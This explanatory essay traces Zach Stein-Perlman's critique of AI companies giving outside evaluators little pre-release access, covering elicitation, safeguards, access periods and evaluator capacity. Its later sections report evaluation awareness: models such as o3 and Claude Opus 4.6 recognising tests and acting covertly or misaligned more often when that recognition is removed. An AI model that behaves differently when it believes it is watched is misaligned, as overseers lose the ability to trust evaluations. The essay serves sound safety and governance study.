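# Zach Stein-Perlman's critique of how AI companies use external evaluators

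## What the 2024 post claimed and what evidence it gave

In an external evaluation, an organisation outside an AI company tests the company's models or reviews its claims about their safety. This mainly concerns the largest general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and some possible abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, could cause severe harm. Dangerous capability evaluations are structured tests for such abilities. AI companies run these tests, and so do non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also runs them. Outsiders who want to test a model before its public release need pre-deployment access, which normally only the company can grant.

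On 24 May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that AI companies were giving external evaluators very little access to their models. His post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), appeared on LessWrong, an online forum read by many AI safety researchers. Less than a month earlier, he had launched AI Lab Watch, a website that listed things AI companies could do to make their work safer and scored the companies against the list. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

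The post opens by rejecting a belief that Stein-Perlman thought common among people working on AI safety, that METR was close to the leading companies and routinely saw their models before release. METR, which operated as ARC Evals until it became a standalone non-profit in December 2023, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. Stein-Perlman wrote that it "seems to have had no special access since then" and that other evaluators seemed to have little.

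For METR, he relied on the organisation's own homepage, where METR described its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. It argued that evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, and added, "We do not yet have such arrangements". This is good evidence that METR had no standing right to test new models, but weaker evidence that it had seen no unreleased model since Claude 2, because METR also mentioned, without dates, some non-public access that companies had given it. That is presumably why he wrote "seems". METR did not present the 2023 work as more than pilots, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

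### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Many companies had brought in outside experts, but Stein-Perlman wrote that most of those experts were doing red-teaming, which he distinguished from evaluation. In external red-teaming, as he described it, a company shares a model with several people who know a dangerous field, such as bioengineering, and each spends about 10 hours on open-ended attempts to make it misbehave. In an external evaluation, the company shares the model with a team that specialises in drawing out what models can do, and the team runs standardised, partly automated tests that it has spent about 10,000 hours developing.

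The two figures are approximate and measure different things, since the 10 hours are time with the model and the 10,000 hours are preparation, but they do convey the difference in effort. An audit, by contrast, is a formal check against stated criteria by a party with the access and standing to report what it finds. Stein-Perlman mostly left audits aside, remarking that he knew of none that companies used against extreme risks, apart from ordinary security and compliance audits.

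He stated that red-teaming cannot substitute for evaluation, but left readers to infer much of the reasoning from the contrast between the two. A biologist can recognise a dangerous answer, but getting the model to produce the most dangerous answer it can is a different skill, which researchers call elicitation. It takes careful prompting, tools, many attempts and sometimes further training of the model. If a biologist gets nothing alarming in 10 hours, the model may lack the ability, or the biologist may not have found the way to bring it out. A team with a prepared set of tests is better placed to tell which, and can run the same tests on the next model and compare the results.

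A footnote adds a second problem, which is that red-teamers usually test models with safeguards on, such as filters and training to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards may stop the biologists but do little to stop a sophisticated attacker, in which case the company learns nothing about the model's underlying ability. Stein-Perlman proposed that, for each safeguard, companies either disable it for the testers or openly claim that users cannot get around it and make that claim part of the argument that the model is safe.

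He used the same reasoning to set the standard of access by which he judged the companies. He wanted evaluators assessing the danger from a released product to have somewhat deeper access than users would get, including a version without safeguards and ideally permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). If evaluators with those advantages fail to elicit a dangerous ability, ordinary users will probably fail too. He thought evaluators needed deep access to assess the danger from theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief would have full access.

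### The record, company by company

Stein-Perlman's entry for OpenAI in May 2024 was "Currently nothing". The company had shared GPT-4 with METR in early 2023. That February it had written that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised to discuss this in more detail later in the year. Stein-Perlman did not believe that it ever had, beyond mentioning the GPT-4 work. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's stated policy for handling severe risks, he found no mention of external evaluation before release. The closest commitment was that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the company's scorecard of its own evaluations, which they could do by checking OpenAI's results without testing the model.

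Anthropic's entry was also "Currently nothing". It had shared Claude 2 with METR in the first half of 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable its models become, mentioned "external audits" only among early thoughts on ASL-4, a safety level for more capable models than it then had. Anthropic had sounded more definite in March 2023, when it announced a plan to commit publicly to letting an independent outside organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. A year later, a forum user quoted that passage in *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible...* and asked whether the company had followed through.

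The post mentions Meta and Microsoft only in connection with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. All the notable American developers joined, committing to external red-teaming in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. The examples included biology, cyberattacks and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and running without human control).

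Most of the companies said they had done the red-teaming. DeepMind reported doing a lot of it on its Gemini models, as did OpenAI on GPT-4. Anthropic reported red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Meta reported it for those risks and explosives. OpenAI and Anthropic had also written about using outside experts to assess their models' biological capabilities. Microsoft was still "building out" its capacity and planned to cover biosecurity and cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman listed no external evaluation, or promise of one, for Meta or Microsoft.

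Google DeepMind was the only developer he credited with recent pre-deployment sharing. It had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that it did not name, apparently including the UK institute, to test for dangerous capabilities. He called this sharing minimal. Both models still had their safety training, 1.0 Ultra also had filters, and DeepMind had not let the testers fine-tune either model. DeepMind had also promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties", which commits it to very little.

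### The correction

The first version of the post omitted the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out the error, and Stein-Perlman corrected the post and acknowledged the mistake in a footnote.

Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes the testing. The outside groups tested a version of the model saved in February 2024. They had black-box access, meaning they could see only the model's outputs. They had access for "a number of weeks", through a chat interface and a programming interface, and could turn the safety filters down or off. Each group chose its own methods. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week. Some probed the model by hand, while others built automated tests and reported numerical results. Google paid the groups, which came from universities, civil society and business, and they checked in regularly with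 Google's teams.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about depth still holds after the correction, since black-box access to a safety-trained model is much less than he asked for. But the correction fits less well with his contrast between red-teaming and evaluation. Someone who tested full-time for even two weeks would have spent about 80 hours with the model, eight times his figure for red-teamers, and groups that wrote their own automated tests were doing something close to evaluation. The post is about access, and he did not pursue how long testers had or what it meant that the company paid them and met them regularly. He wrote little about evaluators' independence beyond remarking that outside evaluation can provide public accountability if the evaluator is free to publish.

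The omission also shows a limit of his method. He worked from information that was public in May 2024, so he could miss a passage in a long technical report and could not see tests that a company kept secret. Few others had gathered more. Stein-Perlman cross-posted the post to the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 May, and Toby Tremlett, who curated it there, said it contained more useful information than Politico's article investigating the same question. Tremlett had drafted a newsletter item on the Politico investigation but dropped it for lack of information.

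### The disputed promise to the UK institute

Politico's article was about a promise that companies had supposedly made to the British government. It is still debatable whether they made it. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A week later, it was still unclear what they had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

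Sunak went further on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A week later, a minister told the Commons that the government had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

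The session's published outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer. In it, ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, join the governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments acknowledge a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen before and after release, and they plan to invest in testing and share results. Developers acknowledge a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. No company commits to giving anyone an unreleased model. Stein-Perlman suspected that the press reports and government releases about a commitment all traced back to this session, which he called "devoid of specific commitments". He was puzzled that the companies had not cleared the matter up.

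The best evidence against his suspicion comes from Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit. On 8 November, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that nine of the most prominent developers had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. He also said the future institute already had model access agreements with companies, under which its inputs would not go into any future version of a model. Clifford had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, but his account is much more specific than the published statement, and he gave it to a parliamentary committee within a week of the event.

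Even as Clifford described it, the promise was weaker than what Stein-Perlman wanted. Under the principle he described, governments should get a model in the same form as the public, so a model sold as a chatbot would go to the testers as a chatbot. Clifford called this a minimum and thought many companies would go beyond it.

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only DeepMind had given the institute access before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models and that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was very difficult to implement, and Meta's spokesperson said that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations.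 According to the newsletter, neither denied having made a promise. After readers challenged the newsletter's writer, the writer concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit, but that nobody could accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment.

Politico may have missed some testing. A participant in an online discussion of the story said that people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had told them privately that DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. This is hearsay, but official statements were consistent with it. The institute had already begun pre-deployment testing, according to techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. However, the first results it published, announced in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, came from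 models already available to the public.

Four days after Stein-Perlman's post, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the agreement as a fact. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, they called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley. They were more careful about whether anyone had refused, and in their full report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), called the institute's reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern". By then the government was using softer language. After the Seoul summit that month, a minister told Parliament that companies had "agreed to the principle that states have a role in testing" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*).

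Stein-Perlman was right about the published text. He was probably wrong that nothing more specific lay behind the reports, given how much detail Clifford offered. The terms of any spoken agreement have never become public, though, and no one could have enforced them. His main claim, that evaluators had little access, does not depend on whether such an agreement existed. Britain still has no law securing such access. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

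## The case for outside testing and the replies to it

Stein-Perlman thought companies should share their unreleased models with evaluators whether or not they had promised to. His AI Lab Watch post gave the reasons in a few lines and took some of them for granted. Over the next two years, people at the companies and the evaluators debated several of them, mostly in comment threads, and he returned to the subject in later posts.

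### What outsiders can add

Stein-Perlman expected external evaluation to improve risk assessment inside the company and, if the evaluator can publish, to make the company accountable to the public. A company may learn a good deal from a confidential test, but the public learns nothing from it.

The bluntest reply came from an employee at one of the companies, as reported by a commenter who had asked about plans to use external evaluators. By the commenter's account, the employee called evaluators "very slow", said the company was "far better at eliciting capabilities from our models", and had been surprised by little that the public had done with released models. The claim about eliciting capabilities is plausible, since a company's staff know how they trained a model and can fine-tune it and run it as often as they like.

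The best evidence against the claim is in Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), which argues that companies were often bad at elicitation. Google DeepMind had only one test of a model's ability to do AI research. At first it gave the model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

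Allowing repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Stein-Perlman thought the success rate over several attempts was closer to real use, because people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models one attempt at AI research tasks.

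DeepMind corrected its own score, so that case shows that a company can underestimate its model, but not that outsiders would have done better. In two of Stein-Perlman's other examples, outsiders got higher scores than the company had. Anthropic tested its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built, and got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic said that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman assumed the reason was that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. In the other example, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, and the model's performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to establish that.

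Stein-Perlman said he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples refute the claim that companies always elicit better, but they don't show who usually does.

Anthropic had admitted to a problem of this kind in its report on Claude 3, which Stein-Perlman quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). The company said that its testers had probably "substantially under-elicited" what the model could do. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that Claude 3 was so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken it across them. That is a fair defence for a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as models approach the thresholds.

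Most of the 2025 post is about a different problem, which better elicitation would not fix. Companies reported strong results and then declared the model safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still judged the model to be below its "high risk" threshold, and did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had done better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten, and still ruled out dangerous cyber abilities. An outside evaluator who could see the company's reasoning and publish an opinion of it would be useful here, however skilled the company's own testers were.

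### Why evaluators need more access than users

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot could guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The evaluator runs a test and finds nothing dangerous. This result is more reassuring if the test would rarely miss the ability in a chatbot that had it. If *p* is the evaluator's initial estimate of the probability that the chatbot has the ability (here, 0.5) and *m* is the probability that the test would miss it, the estimate after a test with no dangerous result is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

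With safeguards on, a capable model will refuse nearly every time, so *m* might be 95%. The evaluator's estimate then falls only from 50% to about 49%, because a capable model and an incapable one both produce nothing useful. If the company removes the safeguards and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, *m* might fall to 10%, and the same failure would lower the estimate to about 9%. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases is why Stein-Perlman wanted evaluators to have more access than users.

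Even if a thorough evaluator fails, users may succeed. There are far more of them, they have months instead of weeks, and they may find tricks or tools that no evaluator thought of.

The same reasoning leads to Stein-Perlman's rule that a company should either switch off each safeguard for testing or defend it openly. If the company defends a safeguard, evaluators can check the defence by trying to break the safeguard. The model's refusals are then evidence that the safeguard works, provided that the evaluators are good at breaking safeguards. The rule prevents a company from counting a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

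Making a safeguard harder to bypass does not help if someone steals the model's weights. Filters usually run on the company's servers, separately from the model, so a thief would not install them. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests and make unlimited attempts without risking a ban. For these reasons, Stein-Perlman asked for evaluators to have deep access when testing for this threat.

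*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that if a company's safety argument depends on evaluators having means that attackers lack, it also depends on nobody stealing the weights. The paper cites expert opinion that determined states could already steal them. A company that relies on limited access thus has to show that its security is good, and evaluating the model cannot show that.

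A thief could also steal a model before its release. Stein-Perlman noted that his post covered only release to the public, and that some testing should happen during training and before a company uses a model internally. Evaluators have since made this point more strongly. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

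### The cost of sharing a model

Companies had given some reasons for sharing so little. Anthropic had said that working with METR "requir[ed] significant science and engineering support on our end", and its co-founder Jack Clark had told Politico that pre-deployment testing was difficult to implement. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be a hard engineering problem, but he could not see why it would be hard to give an evaluator ordinary API access to two versions of the model, one as users would get it and one without safeguards.

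A commenter who had apparently worked on METR's side, and who admitted to oversimplifying, gave a more mundane account. Anthropic had been overhauling the systems that ran its models while METR needed one model to stay online and answer a large volume of requests. Keeping it online with proper access controls was a "big pain". Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. Once the systems were in place, the commenter said, sharing a model took only the click of a button.

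This partly supports Stein-Perlman. The difficulties were real, and a fast-growing company may well be rebuilding its systems again when the next model is ready. But a standing arrangement reduces such difficulties, because the company sets up the access once and names someone to look after it. The same commenter proposed that whenever at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The company would adopt this rule publicly, and a small login tool would show METR when permissions changed.

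Leaks are a more serious risk, and Stein-Perlman raised them himself. An outsider with early access might reveal a product's features or release date, what the model can do, or examples of it misbehaving. A company can protect itself with a confidentiality agreement. However, examples of misbehaviour are among the things the public would most want an evaluator to report, so an agreement that barred every embarrassing disclosure would also remove the accountability Stein-Perlman hoped for. A narrower agreement can protect trade secrets and release dates while allowing evaluators to publish safety findings.

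Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) concluded that deeper access creates security problems and strains capacity, but that companies could probably manage both with technical measures and safeguards that other industries already use. Neither Anthropic nor Clark publicly gave details that would show these burdens to be prohibitive. The burdens may explain why a company would hesitate to give its weights to a small non-profit, but they are a poor explanation for sharing nothing.

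### Whether anyone could do the job

Stein-Perlman wrote as if the existing evaluators were ready to take on the work. In the comments, someone from SecureBio, another organisation, said it would like to test unreleased models for biological risks.

On 30 May 2024, six days after his post, METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which gave companies an argument against him. METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude and described the limits of its pilots. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its results to influence a release decision, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that the evaluators had tested early versions, could not fine-tune them, and never had the final model, which was better in ways relevant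 to the tests. METR also said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, and that it did not need to become an auditor to do so.

In October 2024, after Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, Stein-Perlman complained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the new policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and one other officer. He wrote that a more ambitious approach "would involve strong third-party auditing". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who posts in a personal capacity, replied that he knew of no third party able to perform such an audit, and cited METR's clarification. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' feedback and was funding new evaluators, but that for now a third-party audit seemed to him "a fabricated option", meaning one that looks available but isn't.

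Stein-Perlman disagreed with this reading of METR. METR had written that it was interested in doing such work, and a company could remove the obstacles it described, secrecy and poor access. Anthropic could promise METR access before release, deepen that access and allow METR to publish. He was not certain that this would turn out well, but he thought Anthropic "could be trying much harder". He also pointed out that outsiders could audit a company's security without testing a model.

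Beth Barnes, a co-founder of METR, then joined the thread and conceded part of Hatfield-Dodds's case. METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company, which she understood was annoying for them. But she thought companies' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for work that would take METR less effort, such as commenting on a company's planned tests, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside the company to observe. If a formal arrangement existed and METR was too busy to run a test, she expected both sides would want to say publicly that the missing test was METR's fault.

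Both had an interest in the answer, since Hatfield-Dodds worked for a company under criticism and Barnes for an organisation that wanted access. Barnes's account is more persuasive because she admitted the weakness he had pointed to and named less demanding kinds of oversight that were possible despite it. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does hold for the most demanding version of what Stein-Perlman wanted, a full audit of every major model on a company's schedule. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had also described the lack of widely respected outside organisations as an urgent problem that Anthropic could not directly solve. But evaluators find it hard to hire and train people for work that depends on access nobody has promised them, so the companies' reluctance probably contributed to the shortage.

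Part of the supposedly fabricated option has since become real. METR (2026) published an external review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research and development. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an independent review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers that it has heavily redacted the report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. These developments suggest that Hatfield-Dodds was describing a temporary shortage, though they do not prove that an outsider could have done such a review in October 2024.

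Capacity is still a problem, partly because of money. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An AI company dismissed his concern, suggesting that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

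### Tests that cannot stop a release

Stein-Perlman's argument does not require companies to obey evaluators. He considered a stronger system, in which a company would not release a model until a particular evaluation found it safe, but thought this was unlikely to happen without regulation, at least for meaningful evaluations. He also did not think any existing evaluation was good enough to impose on companies. If governments became interested, evaluators could concentrate on building better ones.

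That leaves providing information as the only way voluntary testing can have an effect, and by 2025 he doubted that too. In a note to his post on evaluation reports, he wrote that dangerous capability evaluations perhaps "don't really matter". He did not expect the results to change companies' safeguards or their training and release decisions much in practice. He thought evaluations might help inform governments, but he did not really see that happening. He was writing about companies' own tests, but his doubts apply equally to an outsider's results if the company is free to ignore them.

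A later critic, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, went further and argued that evaluations do harm. Apollo Research's account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk began by assuming that regulations would require independent audits, and action when the results were worrying. The critic said that no such regulation existed, and knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained. The critic also argued that evaluation took up money and attention that could have gone into campaigning for laws. Finally, the critic thought that companies building something that might cause human extinction ought to prove it safe, and that evaluators had reversed this burden of proof by letting companies carry on until somebody else proves it dangerous.

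Several readers disputed the claim about regulation. They cited the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one thought that evaluators' work had often helped to get such laws passed. The European rules cover external testing only loosely. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define the word. Other readers argued that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists than one that nobody knows how to run. Barnes has similarly said that one of METR's aims is to be ready to make the response better informed if political will to act grows much stronger.

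The critic has good reason to say that voluntary tests give evaluators little power, and Stein-Perlman had conceded this in 2024. The claim that these tests displace regulation is harder to support. It requires that the people and money now in evaluation would otherwise have gone into political campaigning, and that the campaigning would have worked. The critic offered little evidence of either. The sums are also modest. Barnes put METR's budget in 2025 at about $13 million a year.

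The objection about the burden of proof is stronger, because a company can present a reassuring result as permission to proceed even if the evaluator never meant it that way. The UK institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". One reader who thought the critic had overstated the case also worried that an honest report of what a model cannot yet do may make politicians complacent about the next model.

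## How much access and time evaluators have had since 2024

A few months after his post on external evaluators, Stein-Perlman compared how companies tested their own models for dangerous capabilities. He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI and Anthropic close behind, Meta far behind them, and everyone else last. The ranking was tentative because he had relied on the companies' published reports and had not determined which tests were good. He rated all three leading companies poorly on sharing models with outside evaluators before release. He rated DeepMind worst, though in May it had been the only developer he credited with any recent sharing.

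Stein-Perlman asked all three companies to give a few important evaluators better access. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer does not want. If they did not, he wanted them to let Apollo Research test the models and to use Apollo's results in their risk assessments.

Outside testing became more common. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no past evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, which fits Stein-Perlman's account of a gap. It then lists six in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic by April 2025. These partnerships did not always produce early results. METR's entry for GPT-4o dates from August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model.

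In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. OpenAI said external assessments of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Google disclosed less, and when it released Gemini 3, the blogger thezvi complained that it had not named the external testers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among them. By May 2026, Apollo wrote that it had worked with all the frontier companies on testing before release.

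### Access periods and the 20-day standard

The length of evaluators' access is harder to establish because companies often report outside testing without saying how long it lasted. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, mostly in system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models. miclchen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table below draws on this collection for models up to GPT-5.5. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from METR's summary of its tests (METR, 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a summary METR published three weeks later (METR, 2026). The last column converts each period into working days, assuming five per week where exact dates are unavailable.

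| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days from access to the end of testing | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | about three weeks of work | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | four weeks from access to release | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days from access to release | 5 |
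| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks of work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days of testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of access | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days of access | 10 |

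The table leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for want of a dated access period.

The usual point of comparison is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which treats 20 business days or more as suitable for testing a model for most of the severe risks the code covers. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations also from 2025, gives the same figure but calls it "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Both allow for exceptions, and a minor update to a familiar model may need less time. The first three rows of the table also predate the code, so OpenAI did not break any rule by giving METR a week with GPT-4.5.

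Only GPT-5 reaches the benchmark of 20 business days. METR received the first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which is exactly 20 business days counting the first day but not the release day. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark. The median in the table is six days, but the table covers only disclosed cases, and companies that publish no dates may allow more or less time.

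### Time with a model and time spent testing

An evaluator rarely spends the whole access period testing. METR's work on GPT-5 took three of its four weeks of access, and METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI released the model. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Sources sometimes measure the same work differently. For o3, OpenAI's system card lists 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which match if OpenAI counted working days.

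Evaluators spend some of their time checking that their results are valid. In his comparison of the companies, Stein-Perlman recommended finding out why a model failed by reading records of its attempts, since the cause may be an easily fixed fault in the task or the software. An evaluator who finds such a fault has to fix it and run the test again. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

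A drawback of giving evaluators a model earlier is that the company may still be changing it. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. METR (2026) also tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and dated its observations to 23 September. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November, together with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had METR's observations well before the release, but they may not describe the released model exactly. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing more than one version, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

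Extra days are also of limited use when an evaluator's tests have become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It could not find one, and wrote that finding one by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests over the 10 business days.

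### The missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Before the release, CAISI had access to the model for one week and the UK institute had access for three working days. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January. The system card does not say how long Apollo had access, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

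Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to the system card, it expected that "developing these experiments would have taken a significant amount of time". The difficulty was probably evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research organisation AVERI, lists Opus 4.6 among the models that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test. If a model behaves well while reasoning that it is being tested, the evaluator learns little about how it will behave with ordinary users.

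Apollo had measured this effect in a joint project with OpenAI by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it was produced. When the researchers removed passages in which the model recognised a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who only watched o3's unedited behaviour would have underestimated how often it acted covertly.

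An evaluator can run its existing tests in a few days. If the results are ambiguous, it must design, build and check an experiment to distinguish between the possible explanations, and a short access period doesn't leave time for that. This matters most for new models that behave in unfamiliar ways, which most need outside scrutiny. Nobody has published an estimate of how long Apollo's experiments would have taken, so 20 business days might not have been enough either. Apollo's decision was not a finding that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Anthropic disclosed the decision but released the model without Apollo's assessment.

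More time might not have been enough without deeper access. The o3 experiment depended on editing the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow. Anthropic, which had full access, ran a related experiment on Opus 4.6. When it suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever access a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the Opus 4.6 case is a good argument for it, because Anthropic could run an experiment relevant to the question its evaluator had left open.

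### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy that separates three things people often lump together as "access": what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each level to one of the standards the EU code uses to define "appropriate" access.

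At AL1, which they match to "best practice", evaluators have black-box access, can read the model's reasoning and can switch off the filters. They can also use saved versions from different points in training and a version without refusal training. The company gives them limited information, such as the model's standing instructions, a list of its safeguards and brief statements about the company's own test results. With this access, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate what the model can do. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they may miss a dangerous answer that appears only after an unusual one.

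AL2, which the paper equates with "the state of the art", adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it. Evaluators also see how the filters respond to each request and get a detailed description of the company's own tests, so they can target their attacks on the safeguards more precisely.

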